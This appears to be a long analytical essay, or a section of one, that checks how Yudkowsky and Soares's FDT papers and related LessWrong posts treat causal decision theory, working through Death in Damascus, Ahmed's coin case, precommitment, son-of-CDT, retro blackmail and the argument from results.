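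- Flee: p × $999,000 − (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 − $1,000

If she is 90 per cent confident that she will stay, staying is worth $100,000 and fleeing $899,000. If she is 90 per cent confident that she will flee, staying is worth $900,000 and fleeing $99,000. So neither option is ratifiable. The two are equal when

(1 − p) × 1,000,000 = p × 1,000,000 − 1,000

which gives p = 1,001,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.5005. She is then 50.05 per cent confident that she will stay, as Yudkowsky and Soares say. The small excess over one half makes up for the cost of the journey.

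At that point each option is worth 0.4995 × $1,000,000 = $499,500. Yudkowsky and Soares give $500,500, which follows if staying gains $1,000 and fleeing costs nothing. This doesn't quite fit their description of the problem, but it adds $1,000 to every outcome, so it doesn't change any choice.

They describe the agent's deliberation less well. They have her expect to stay, conclude that she should flee, become almost certain that she will flee, conclude that she should stay, and so on. She loops only because she becomes nearly certain of her next move each time she reconsiders. Levinstein and Soares explain the method properly in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. The agent becomes somewhat more confident that she will take whichever option looks better, then recalculates. If the steps are suitably small, she settles at 50.05 per cent.

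Yudkowsky and Soares later mention this way out, crediting Arntzenius and Joyce. *Death in Damascus*, a page on Arbital, which also hosted Yudkowsky's introduction to logical decision theory, describes an agent who observes her first impulse and reconsiders until she reaches a "self-ratifying" decision. The page explains that this works for another dilemma but not for Death in Damascus, where every definite decision undermines itself.

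### When both options look equally good

The calculation gives the agent credences about what she will choose, but she still has to make the choice. Yudkowsky and Soares call Joyce's method a "ratification procedure". In a footnote, they say that an agent who follows it picks at random among the best options, in proportion to her credences, using a source of randomness that Death can predict but she can't. She therefore flees 49.95 per cent of the time.

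This is not Joyce's view. He says his agent will end up "correctly indifferent" between her options, and that rationality requires only that she maximise expected utility given all her evidence. Both options do that, so she may take either. "Ratification" is also a poor name for his method, because neither option is ratifiable. Once she is on the road to Aleppo, she will believe Damascus would have been safer. Arntzenius had argued that a rational person should never be able to foresee regretting her decision. Joyce's paper argues against him that an agent can rationally choose something she knows she will regret.

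The best evidence that the footnote is wrong comes from Soares himself. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, he and Levinstein report that Joyce permits the agent either to stay or to go. They then introduce the mental coin as an assumption of their own, "for the sake of generality". Other philosophers had also distinguished these views. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, attributes to Arntzenius and Wallace the idea that deliberation ends in a "mixed" decision, argues that it often relies on a miscalculation of expected utility, and tentatively defends Joyce's alternative. (Levinstein and Soares read Arntzenius differently, as saying only what the agent should believe.)

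The mistake makes less difference than one might expect. If the agent could foresee that she would break the tie by staying, she would be confident that Death was in Damascus and would no longer be indifferent. So she must be unable to predict how she will break the tie. If her credences are accurate, agents in her position will flee about half the time, whether or not they toss a mental coin. Schwarz describes this in much the same way, and quotes William Harper's remark that the agent "will have reasoned herself into becoming a chance device".

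Yudkowsky and Soares's first objection therefore still holds in a weaker form. Joyce permits the agent to flee, though he does not require it, so she may spend $1,000 on a journey that she knows will end in her death. Yudkowsky and Soares think she should obviously stay and save the money.

Levinstein and Soares make a similar slip about Murder Lesion. They say that an agent who follows CDT will shoot with a probability of 25 per cent, however strong the correlation between shooting and the lesion. But 25 per cent is her credence that she has the lesion. If the probability of the lesion given each act stays at its initial value, her credence that she will shoot is about 32 per cent. The two figures match only when the correlation is nearly perfect.

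Levinstein and Soares are otherwise fair to Joyce. They discuss Egan's best-known case, in which you can press a button that kills all psychopaths but are quite confident that only a psychopath would press it. Egan thought CDT gave the wrong answer. Levinstein and Soares say that CDT with Joyce's method gets the case close to right, since the agent ends up highly confident that she won't press the button.

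### A coin for a dollar

Yudkowsky and Soares's second objection is more serious. Suppose someone offers the agent a truly random coin for $1. She will certainly die without it, but if she lets it decide where she goes, Death has only an even chance of finding her, so it seems obvious that she should buy it.

Under CDT, at least as Yudkowsky and Soares apply it, she doesn't buy the coin. If Death is in Damascus, tossing it gives her an even chance of getting $0 or $999,000. If he is in Aleppo, it gives her an even chance of getting $1,000,000 or losing $1,000. Either way the toss is worth $499,500, or $499,499 after she pays for the coin. At the balance point, staying and fleeing are each worth $499,500, a dollar more than buying the coin.

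Stopping deliberation earlier would not help her either. The values of staying and fleeing add up to $999,000 whatever p is, so at least one of them is worth $499,500 or more, and buying the coin does not look best at any credence. Yudkowsky and Soares have their agent say, "I've decided that I'd rather take my chances with certain death."

The argument comes from Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014). Yudkowsky and Soares cite Ahmed twice when discussing it, once for a fuller treatment and once for "similar concerns". They don't say that the coin example is his, though Levinstein and Soares explicitly credit him.

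The objection is forceful because the agent's evaluation of her options doesn't match her beliefs. At the balance point, she is certain that she and Death will be in the same city. If she declines the coin, she expects to die and has a 49.95 per cent chance of wasting $1,000, so her expected payoff is −$499.50. Yet she values each option at half a million dollars, because she evaluates it as though Death's location had nothing to do with her choice.

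### What causal decision theorists reply

Schwarz was right that causal decision theorists have replies to Ahmed's case, but they disagree about what an agent who follows CDT should do.

Joyce defended CDT against Ahmed in a 2018 chapter, "Deliberation and Stability in Newcomb Problems and Pseudo-Newcomb Problems", which came too late for the first version of the FDT paper. But his 2012 paper already makes an objection to EDT that could be used to reply. An evidential decision theorist evaluates each act as if she were sure she would perform it, so she values shooting from the standpoint of someone certain to shoot, and not shooting from the standpoint of someone certain not to. These standpoints contradict each other, and at least one of them conflicts with her actual beliefs. Joyce thinks she should evaluate all her acts from the same standpoint, using everything she knows.

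One objection to the case for the coin is that it calculates the value of staying as if the agent were sure she would stay, and therefore sure that Death was in Damascus, but calculates the value of tossing as if she were sure she would toss. If she sticks to her actual credences, there is a 49.95 per cent chance that Death is in Aleppo and that staying would save her. The coin can't improve that chance by enough to cover its price.

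This is a consistent position, but the coin makes it look unattractive. The agent already knows that if she declines, she will die. Joyce's principle requires her to use evidence about what her acts will cause, and this isn't evidence of that kind, so she sets it aside. Yudkowsky and Soares object to this mismatch between her beliefs and the scenarios she imagines, but they don't mention Joyce's reason for accepting it. They call her behaviour "wildly irrational" and add, omitting the technical details, that randomising in the manner of Arntzenius or Joyce does no better. These remarks would not persuade someone who already agrees with Joyce.

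Another kind of reply questions the story itself. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation at the London School of Economics, argues that Death's extraordinary ability to predict doesn't fit easily with a coin he can't predict. The story needs to explain why the coin is an exception, and Lu thinks that once it does, it is no longer clear that the agent should pay. The worry applies to Yudkowsky and Soares, who first set their dilemma in a deterministic world and then introduce a truly random coin. They could say that Death missed something about the coin when he made his observations, but they don't discuss the problem. Lu also observes that most papers mentioning Ahmed's case, including both of Soares's, take Ahmed's conclusion as given.

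Schwarz answers in a 2017 blog post, also called *Dicing with death*, where he points out that the result depends on what Death can predict. An agent who can't decide between the cities will still end up in one of them, and Death may or may not be able to foresee which. Schwarz assigns survival a value of 10 and death a value of 0, and the coin costs a small fee, d.

| What Death can predict | Average for an undecided CDT agent | Average for an EDT agent |
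|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 − d |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how indecision ends | apparently 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | apparently 0 | 0 |

The CDT agent does better in the top two rows. But Ahmed's argument depends on the third row, and Yudkowsky and Soares clearly have that row in mind too, since they stipulate that Death can predict any source of randomness except the coin. Pointing to the other rows therefore doesn't answer them.

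Schwarz answers the third row by arguing that CDT, properly understood, does not recommend indecision there. In Skyrms's models, a deliberating agent compares each option with the value of her present state of indecision. Normally that value is the average of the options' values, weighted by her credences. But if Death can foresee how her indecision will end, remaining undecided is fatal. On Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, the undecided state is worth −$499.50, while staying, fleeing and buying the coin each look worth about half a million dollars. So she has a reason to stop being undecided, and her deliberation does not settle at 50.05 per cent.

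Her deliberation can't stably settle anywhere else. If she is sure she will stay, or sure she will flee, the other option looks better. If she is sure she will buy the coin, Death's location no longer depends on a prediction of where she will end up, so going straight to one of the cities gives her about the same chance of survival and saves the fee.

Schwarz calls this result "a little awkward", but he finds it intuitive. He asks us to imagine that the agent must give up both arms to get the coin. Under EDT she would still do so, since otherwise she is certain to die. But if she is confident that she will do so, she should think she could walk to Aleppo with a fair chance of keeping both her life and her arms. He suspects that people favour the coin because they assume some option must be rational, and can see that the other two aren't.

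He considers saying that decision theory is silent in such cases, or adding a rule for choosing among unstable states. The rule could rank the states by how well the agent expects to do in each, and he notes that deciding to buy the coin then ranks first. On Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, an agent who is sure she will buy it expects $499,499, one who is sure she will stay expects $0, and one who is sure she will flee expects −$1,000. Without the coin, being sure to stay ranks first. So with this rule, an agent who follows CDT makes the choices that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend in both cases. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is stable there and the rule doesn't apply.

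Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider this version of CDT, though it is hard to blame them for missing a blog post from the year their paper appeared. They present the coin as a problem for CDT in general. Levinstein and Soares are more careful, saying in a footnote that the case counts against Joyce's and Arntzenius's versions and that some other version might recommend buying the coin.

Schwarz has since become less sure than he was in his report. In a later post on decision problems without equilibria, he writes that he had been assuming that an act is permissible only if it is ratifiable, and that an agent with no ratifiable option should settle into a stable state of indecision. For problems that allow neither a ratifiable option nor stable indecision, he says, "I'm not sure what to say".

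Levinstein and Soares also offer a case that they think deliberation can't fix. In Death on Olympus, travel between the cities is free, and surviving in either is worth $1,000. The agent can also pay to climb Mount Olympus. If Death meets her there, she gets to talk to the gods, which leaves her $500 ahead after the cost of the climb. If he doesn't, she ends up $1 behind. Wherever Death is, climbing is worse for her than going to either city. So she doesn't climb under any standard version of CDT, and she dies with nothing, while a climber dies with $500.

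A committed two-boxer can treat this as another Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz's ranking makes that harder. Here too, no state is stable, and the agent expects to do best in the state where she is certain that she will climb. A causal decision theorist who uses the ranking to justify buying the coin must therefore either rule out dominated options beforehand or accept that her theory sometimes recommends one.

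## Do these texts ignore precommitment and self-modification?

An agent who follows CDT can avoid losing money to predictors if she hears about them early enough. Suppose she learns of Newcomb's problem a day before the predictor studies her, and can hire a guard who will stop her from touching box A. Hiring him is a precommitment, a step that binds her later choice. It leads the predictor to expect her to take one box, so it helps cause box B to be full. Under CDT, this effect counts like any other, so she should hire the guard.

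So a CDT agent is likely to leave with $1,000 only if she had no chance to bind herself, or if the chance came too late. It would be misleading to say that CDT always leads to this outcome. If Yudkowsky and his colleagues had not mentioned that she could bind herself, they would have made CDT look much more self-defeating than it is.

### What a precommitment is worth

Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, both about agents who have bound themselves and about agents who haven't. Before the prediction, being bound to one box is worth $990,000 to the agent, and staying unbound is worth $11,000 if she is sure to take both. Under CDT these figures are correct at this stage, because whether she binds herself affects the prediction. An evidential decision theorist would also get them later, in front of the boxes. Under CDT she should therefore pay up to $979,000 for the guard.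 If the predictor is right with probability r, binding is worth $1,000,000r and staying unbound is worth $1,001,000 − $1,000,000r, so a free precommitment is worth making even with a much less accurate predictor, as long as r is above 0.5005.

Once the predictor has filled the boxes, the guard can't affect what is in box B. He can only stop the agent from taking $1,000, so she should turn him away even if he works for free.

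Parfit's hitchhiker is in a similar position. She needs a lift to the city from a driver who can detect lies but can't enforce the $1,000 payment she would owe on arrival. Yudkowsky and Soares value her rescue at $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, she should keep the money according to CDT, because paying gets her nothing. The same is true under EDT, since she already knows she is safe. If she can foresee this, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her behind.

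If the driver misjudges 1% of payers and 1% of non-payers, a traveller who would pay can expect to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. One who wouldn't pay can expect to lose 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. A way of binding herself to pay is therefore worth $979,010 to her in the desert, but once she is in the city, she would pay up to $1,000 to be released from it. EDT also recommends making the commitment in the desert and getting out of it in the city, so the case isn't a problem for CDT in particular.

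### What the technical texts say

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge all this in the FDT paper, and they use CDT's approval of precommitment as a premise. They borrow a thought experiment from Yudkowsky's 2010 manuscript, in which a CDT agent is offered the chance to commit to taking one box in Newcomb's problem, before the prediction, or to not smoking in the smoking lesion case, before the cancer spreads. Citing the philosopher Simon Burgess (2004), they say she would readily accept the first offer and refuse the second. By their figures, committing to one box gains her $979,000, while committing not to smoke costs her $1,000 without improving her health. They conclude that the two problems, which Gibbard and Harper had treated alike, differ in a way that matters to a decision.

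In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky also reports that the rival theories agree about precommitting, and he sets out the causal decision theorist's reply before answering it. He objects that CDT is reflectively inconsistent, meaning that an agent who follows it would abandon it if she could.

Yudkowsky and Soares also write that CDT agents would precommit to one-boxing in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, and would pay to bind themselves to refuse blackmail. They say that under CDT an agent should rewrite herself to stop using CDT in future dilemmas but keep using it in any that have already begun. They cite Frank Arntzenius for this and add that Burgess and Joyce accept the result and hold that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time. Their source for Joyce's view is a private conversation in 2015, so readers can't check exactly what he conceded.

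Soares and Fallenstein raise this objection to their own work, asking why programmers should work out the right decision theory if an intelligent machine could improve its own. They grant that a machine that started with CDT could modify itself to remove much of the behaviour they criticise. Their answer depends on which decision rule the machine would adopt instead.

### Son-of-CDT

LessWrong writers use "son-of-CDT" for the decision rule that an agent following CDT would adopt if it could rewrite itself. According to Soares and Fallenstein, an agent that rewrites itself at time t will adopt the rule of always doing what would have been best by causal reasoning at time t. The agent will then judge each later act by what committing to it at time t could have caused.

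They illustrate this with a machine that will play a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy. Mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player, and mutual defection is worth 1. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The machine can rewrite itself at time 1. Someone copies it at time 2, both copies can rewrite themselves at time 3, and they play at time 4.

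At time 1, whatever rule the machine adopts will end up in both players, so rewriting itself to cooperate causes both to cooperate, and it expects 2 instead of 1. At time 3, a rewrite affects only the player that makes it. Each copy treats the other's choice as independent of its own, sees nothing to gain from becoming a cooperator, and stays a defector. So if the machine doesn't rewrite itself at time 1, both copies end up with 1. The machine's preferences stay the same throughout, as Soares and Fallenstein stress, but by time 3 its rewriting can no longer cause both players to cooperate.

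Son-of-CDT respects a correlation if the rewrite causally influenced it. This is nearly the same as respecting correlations that arise after the rewrite and ignoring older ones, but the two can differ. Suppose a machine rewrites itself on Monday and then faces two Newcomb predictors, each 99 per cent accurate. One scanned its code on Sunday, before the rewrite, and the other on Tuesday. Both fill their boxes on Wednesday. The rewrite influenced the Tuesday scan, so the machine takes one box from that predictor. The rewrite did not influence the Sunday scan, so the machine takes both boxes from the other predictor, even though she fills them two days after the rewrite.

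On Monday, the machine reasons causally that committing to one box gains it $979,000 against the predictor who scans it on Tuesday but loses it $1,000 against the one who scanned it on Sunday. It therefore commits only against the Tuesday predictor. It leaves with an average of $990,000 from that predictor and $11,000 from the Sunday one, even though both predict it equally well.

### Retro blackmail

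Soares and Fallenstein designed a case to exploit this gap. They start from an ordinary blackmail story. A trading program has become rich, and a researcher who is very good at predicting such programs gets hold of its code. She has a virus that would cost her and the program $150 million each. Once deployed, it can be stopped only by a payment of $100 million within a day. She will deploy it only if she is quite sure that the program will pay.

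Under CDT, the program should pay once the researcher has deployed the virus, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. Before she takes the code, however, CDT implies that the program should commit to refusing, because she will then see in the code that it won't pay and will leave it alone.

In the retro version, the researcher already has a copy of the program's original code when the program gets its chance to rewrite itself. She knows about that chance, and works out from the old code whether the program will use it. Let p be the program's credence that she will deploy the virus. Under CDT, rewriting has no influence on p, because her prediction depends on the old code. The expected results, in millions of dollars, are:

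- Rewrite itself to refuse: −150p
- Stay as it is, and pay if blackmailed: −100p

So the program does not rewrite itself. If p is 1, rewriting itself would cost it $50 million, and Soares and Fallenstein note that it would pay $49 million to avoid doing so. The researcher can foresee that it won't rewrite itself, so she deploys the virus and collects $100 million. If the program instead reasoned that her model would match its decision, whatever that was, it would rewrite itself. She would foresee that too, and the program would lose nothing.

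Acting sooner would not have helped, because the original code is as old as the program and nothing the program does can influence what that code contains. Choosing whole policies instead of single acts, as UDT does, would not be enough either. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a version of CDT that selects policies would refuse to pay in the ordinary blackmail case but still pay in the retro one. They think the agent must also treat its choice as fixing the output of every copy of its algorithm, including the one in the researcher's head.

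The case is a good answer to anyone who expects a machine that follows CDT to repair all its own faults. It gives a committed two-boxer less trouble, since turning down the change is much like taking both boxes after the predictor has left. She can also point out that the program's designers are in a better position than the program. Their choice of original code does influence what the researcher will read. By CDT's own standard, they should therefore write a program that refuses. Soares and Fallenstein say as much about the ordinary case, where CDT tells the agent to pay but tells its builders to build a refuser. A causal decision theorist can thus agree that nobody should install CDT in such a machine. (MacAskill suggests applying CDT's standard to decision procedures as well as to acts, which would give this result.)

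### The popular versions

Although the 2008 post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* is short and written for general readers, Yudkowsky says in it that even causal decision theorists agree that you should precommit to taking one box if you can. A later summary of the post omits this point. *[SEQ RERUN] Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality*, part of a series that invited LessWrong users to reread old posts, reproduces a few sentences from the site's wiki, which say that the rational move seems to be punished consistently and that people whose way of thinking keeps failing should change it. So short a summary has to leave things out, but someone who read nothing else would not learn that CDT recommends precommitting before the prediction is made.

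Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, has found more serious omissions. Although he is sympathetic to one-boxing, he argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that LessWrong writers often underrate what CDT agents can achieve by committing themselves.

One of his examples comes from Arbital's introduction to logical decision theory for computer scientists. In its account, "a truly pure causal decision agent" would dismiss the arguments for cooperating with a program called Fairbot2 because she can't change what it has already played. DiGiovanni accepts that a CDT agent will defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if she arrives with no options except cooperating and defecting. But if the players can read each other's code, she can submit a program that cooperates when the other player's code is identical to its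 own and defects otherwise. This is an ordinary causal strategy, because the other program reads hers and responds to it. The Arbital sentence is true of the agent it describes, but computer scientists may be especially likely to wonder what program she would have written beforehand.

DiGiovanni also discusses an essay in which Soares argues that problems like Newcomb's are common in everyday life. In one of Soares's examples, a job candidate's demeanour affects both how confidently she acts and how much the interviewer likes her. Soares says that she should resolve to be bold, and that a CDT agent who did this would be using something other than causal reasoning during the interview. DiGiovanni calls this misleading. Resolving to be bold has good effects on her demeanour, so CDT recommends it. And if the resolution binds her, being timid is no longer an option when the interview starts,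 so being bold doesn't violate CDT.

Soares plainly hadn't overlooked precommitment in that essay. He and DiGiovanni disagree about what an agent is doing when she carries one out.

### From "bind yourself" to "act as if bound"

Yudkowsky and Soares have the same disagreement with academic causal decision theorists. Both sides accept the middle two columns of this table, at least for agents who care only about the stated payoffs.

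| Case | Does CDT tell her to bind herself, given the chance? | CDT's advice if she is unbound | FDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, with advance warning | yes, to one box | both boxes | one box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | yes, to paying | don't pay | pay |
| Smoking lesion | no | smoke | smoke |
| Retro blackmail | no | pay | refuse |

Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory is flawed if it gives different answers in those two columns. If it is rational to bind yourself to an act, they argue, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though you had. Binding oneself takes foresight and can cost money. Since the act is what counts in practice, an agent who acts the same way without a guard or a contract gets the benefit for free. They also expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use, whereas under CDT an agent should abandon the theory as soon as she can.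 As far as they know, an agent following FDT never has to do this in fair problems. Their FDT agent does not want to switch to CDT even temporarily, including after she has received a blackmail letter.

Schwarz argues in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that an agent who has bound herself is no longer deciding. He agrees that she should bind herself to one box before the prediction if she can, and he has some sympathy for the view of Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne that ideally rational agents need this capacity. But he thinks that using it turns her future self into an automaton, who blindly carries out a plan at the boxes instead of weighing her options and choosing box B. So in his view, a rational agent might end up taking one box, but she can't rationally decide to take one.

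Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, makes a related point with Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which you are paid if a scanner detects that you intend to drink a toxin. He thinks this puzzle and Newcomb's problem both show that you can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it. The money is a reason to form the intention, but the scan is over before you drink, so drinking can't affect whether you are paid.

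On CDT's terms, Yudkowsky and Soares's inference fails. Binding oneself is worth $979,000 because it affects the predictor, and an unbound agent who takes one box does not affect the predictor. Similarly, the reasons to insure a house before a fire are not reasons to start paying premiums after it has burned down. At both times the agent follows the same standard of doing what will have the best effects, but she can influence less at the later time.

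The word "predictably" is meant to close this gap. An agent who predictably takes one box will usually find a million dollars in it, whether or not anything binds her. But her predictability was settled before the prediction, and a causal decision theorist will say that she can't improve it now. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that her act and the prediction both depend on the output of her decision function. FDT rests on this subjunctive dependence, so it can't serve as a neutral reason to leave CDT. They partly acknowledge this when they write that the argument from precommitment gets its force from another argument, that FDT agents end up with more utility.

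Schwarz's position is also awkward when an agent can bind herself without any outside mechanism. Anyone can see that a guard or a contract binds her, but an ideally rational agent might be able to bind herself just by making a firm resolution. Two travellers might reach Parfit's city and pay the same amount. The first resolved in the desert to pay and is now carrying out her resolution. The second follows FDT and decides to pay only when she is at the cash machine. Both would say that they are doing what it was best to be committed to. Schwarz has to say that only the second is irrational, because only she is still making a choice.

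CDT and logical decision theories differ more clearly when an agent has had no warning. Supporters of logical decision theories say that their agents can then cooperate without having planned for it. DiGiovanni replies that such an agent either committed herself to the theory earlier or is adopting it only now. If she committed herself earlier, a CDT agent could have made a similar commitment. If she is adopting it now, someone has to explain why her decision should be so closely tied to the other party's. He doesn't think that both consulting the same theory on paper is enough to tie their decisions together.

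### Binding oneself just in case

Some philosophers suggest that, since people may get no warning, everyone should commit in advance to taking one box in case they ever meet such a predictor. Schwarz attributes this suggestion to Spohn. It leads naturally to theories like FDT, because if we should make ourselves into people who automatically do what successful agents do, it is natural to add that we should deliberately choose our acts on that basis.

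Schwarz doubts that CDT supports such a general commitment. He describes a case called Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon has tried to detect what you would do in Newcomb's original problem. She has put a million dollars in an opaque box if she found that you would take both boxes there, and nothing if she found that you would take only one. A second box holds $1,000, and everyone who faces this demon should take both boxes. If her detection is perfect, people who have committed to one-boxing in the original problem leave with $1,000, and two-boxers leave with $1,001,000.

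If she is instead right 99 per cent of the time, the commitment costs $980,000 on average in Newcomb's Revenge and gains $979,000 in the original problem. An agent who is equally likely to meet either demon should therefore not make the commitment. Schwarz sees no reason to think one is more likely than the other.

A commenter on his post disagreed, arguing that people often offer us trust or power because of what they think we will do with it, and that hardly anyone rewards us for being the sort of person who would abuse it. Schwarz conceded that problems like Newcomb's might be common if people cared only about money, pleasure or years in prison. But real people, he said, also care about the other prisoner, their own integrity and reputation, and punishing those who make unfair offers.

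### Changing what the agent wants

Schwarz had already used this idea in his post on FDT. A designer who wants agents that cooperate and resist blackmail can keep CDT and change the agents' desires instead.

In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, each twin serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A selfish CDT agent confesses. If she instead cares about her twin's years in prison as much as her own, she wants to minimise the total.

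| | Twin stays silent | Twin confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 2 years | 10 years |
| Confess | 10 years | 10 years |

Silence is now never worse and sometimes better, so CDT recommends it. Similarly, a man with enough pride would rather expose a blackmailer and suffer for it than pay her. She can foresee this, so she doesn't blackmail him. Schwarz says that if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares what happens to others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that situation practically never arises.

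This approach works well in Parfit's hitchhiker. If breaking her word would feel as bad to the traveller as losing $1,500, then under CDT she pays the $1,000 when she reaches the city. So she can honestly promise in the desert to pay, without a contract or FDT.

One commenter objected that this confuses an agent's goals with her strategy for reaching them. If we may adjust the goals whenever a theory gives bad results, we have no standard for comparing theories. Schwarz replied that someone still has to decide what counts as a good result, and that in his view FDT gives the wrong answer in every case his post describes. The objection is stronger given what Soares and Fallenstein wanted, which was a procedure that finds the best act for whatever preferences it is given. A machine that has come to value revenge no longer has the preferences its designers started with.

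Pride also makes an agent refuse blackmailers she can't deter. In the mechanical blackmail case from the FDT paper, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000. A CDT agent will refuse only if giving in would feel worse to her than losing another $999,000. If she is that proud, she will also refuse a blackmailer who picks victims at random, and lose $1,000,000 instead of $1,000.

An FDT agent takes account of how the blackmailer chooses. She refuses if the chance that the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay is below 0.1 per cent, and pays if it is higher. (Yudkowsky and Soares say that she pays at 0.011 per cent, but by their own calculation the figure should be 0.11.) A designer could give the CDT agent a subtler pride, which she feels only towards people who targeted her because they expected her to pay. The more precisely the designer limits it to such people, the more closely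 the agent will behave as FDT recommends.

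## Is it fair to say that causal decision theorists lose?

Yudkowsky and Soares base most of their case for FDT on results. They write that it "outperforms" CDT in Newcomb's problem and that its followers "achieve more utility". Causal decision theorists agree about who ends up with the money in these problems, but since 1978 they have denied that getting the money means having chosen well. A reader new to the subject could miss this disagreement and conclude that CDT has lost.

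### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Philosophers named the argument from results after a question one-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells imagines two people who face the problem every month, each time believing it is the only time. Eva takes one box and nearly always gets $1,000,000. Casey takes both and nearly always gets $1,000. According to one-boxers, the best explanation for this difference is that Eva chooses rationally and Casey doesn't.

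Some people state the argument in terms of expected returns. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, one-boxing has an expected return of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. Wells objects that these are the values that EDT's formula gives. Anyone who says that a rational agent maximises them has already assumed that CDT is wrong. The version about Eva's and Casey's winnings doesn't assume this.

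Gibbard and Harper replied in 1978 that if someone predicts behaviour well and rewards irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis and Joyce took the same view. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer tells her richer friend, "you had more money in front of you!"

Joyce's version of the problem makes this reply more appealing. On Monday, a psychologist who knows you well offers you $1,000. He tells you that on Friday he paid $1,000,000 into your bank account if he expected you to refuse the offer, and nothing if he expected you to accept. Refusing the $1,000 now won't change what he deposited on Friday.

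Wells defends the reply with a case he calls Bluecomb, in which an observer filled the opaque box yesterday if she judged that you have blue eyes. Blue-eyed people who take one box get much richer than green-eyed people who take both, but they would have been richer still if they had taken both. They had better opportunities and wasted part of them, and Wells thinks the same is true of Eva. Suppose the predictor scans brains for some neural property that one-boxers tend to have. Only people with the property get a chance at the million.

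A follower of FDT would also take both boxes in Bluecomb, because her eye colour doesn't depend on what her decision function returns. But she would say that a good prediction of her choice does depend on it. So the comparison with eye colour works only for someone who already thinks that causal dependence is the only kind that matters.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis asks whether one-boxers could accept Gibbard and Harper's moral using their own idea of rationality. He imagines a predictor who convincingly announces that he has rewarded people he expected to be irrational by EDT's standard. An agent who believes him will regard the supposedly irrational choice as excellent evidence that she is rich, so EDT recommends it. The choice is therefore not irrational by EDT's standard, and Lewis concludes that the story contradicts itself. The same story told with CDT's standard is consistent,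 because a two-boxer can know exactly which choice the predictor rewards and still have no reason to make it.

Greene (2018) points out in *Success-First Decision Theories* that when agents can see the money in both boxes, followers of EDT end up as poor as followers of CDT. Someone with a third theory can then ask both groups why they aren't rich.

### Alphabetical decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares report the causal decision theorists' reply, citing Joyce, and accept part of it. They imagine an "alphabetical decision theory", which tells the agent to pick the option that comes first alphabetically. If a predictor rewarded people who followed this rule and punished everyone else, the followers would prosper, but their success would not show that the rule is rational. The LessWrong post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* has a similar example, in which a demon scans people's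 brains and tortures anyone who is more than minimally rational.

Yudkowsky and Soares give two reasons for thinking that Newcomb's problem is different. First, there are independent grounds for dismissing an isolated success of alphabetical decision theory or EDT, because alphabetical decision theory gives bad advice almost everywhere else and, they think, EDT gives bad advice about smoking. They don't think there are such grounds for dismissing FDT. Second, a two-boxer can't assume that one-boxing is irrational, because that is the question in dispute.

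That is correct, but two-boxers use the reply mainly to block the inference from Eva's wealth to her rationality. Their case for taking both boxes rests on other arguments, such as the one about the friend who has seen inside box B.

The other reason is that the alphabetical predictor rewards people for how they decide, while Newcomb's predictor responds only to what she expects them to do. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, she "doesn't punish rational agents; she punishes two-boxers". This difference is real, but it doesn't answer the complaint that by the time Casey chooses, the predictor has already decided how much money to put in front of him.

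### Three ways to keep score

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, whether causal decision theorists lose depends heavily on the choice of measure. Suppose again that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, and that everyone takes both boxes if box B is empty.

One measure is the average payoff of each type of agent. Agents who would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing box B full receive $990,010 on average, while those who would take both receive $11,000.

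Another measure is how much an agent gets, given what she sees. Once she sees that box B is full, she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking only box B.

One can also ask what payoff the agent should have expected before she looked. If she believes the predictor is 99 per cent accurate, and lets the forecast vary with her policy, her expectations match those averages, but only because her belief is true. Suppose instead that the predictor is a fraud who tosses a coin to decide whether to fill box B. Agents who would take one box then average $500,500, and agents who would take both average $501,000. An agent who trusts the predictor would still expect far more from one-boxing.

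Even the agent's beliefs before looking don't support one-boxing unless the forecast varies with her policy. If the predictor has already left, a causal decision theorist will evaluate both policies using the same credence q that box B is full.

| Measure | Would take one box if B is full | Would take both if B is full |
|---|---|---|
| Average over agents of each type | $990,010 | $11,000 |
| Payoff once she sees that B is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
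| Expected before looking, forecast varies with policy | $990,010 | $11,000 |
| Expected before looking, forecast held fixed | $999,000q + $1,000 | $1,000,000q + $1,000 |

Defenders of CDT use the second row, or the fourth if the agent hasn't looked yet. Yudkowsky and Soares use the first and third.

Schwarz says CDT agents do better in an "obvious sense", because anyone who actually faces a full box gets more by taking both. In the comments under his post, he grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He thinks a fairer test would compare the theories over a wide range of decision problems, no matter how the agents came to face them. By that test, selfish CDT agents generally do better. He adds that he can't prove his test is the right one.

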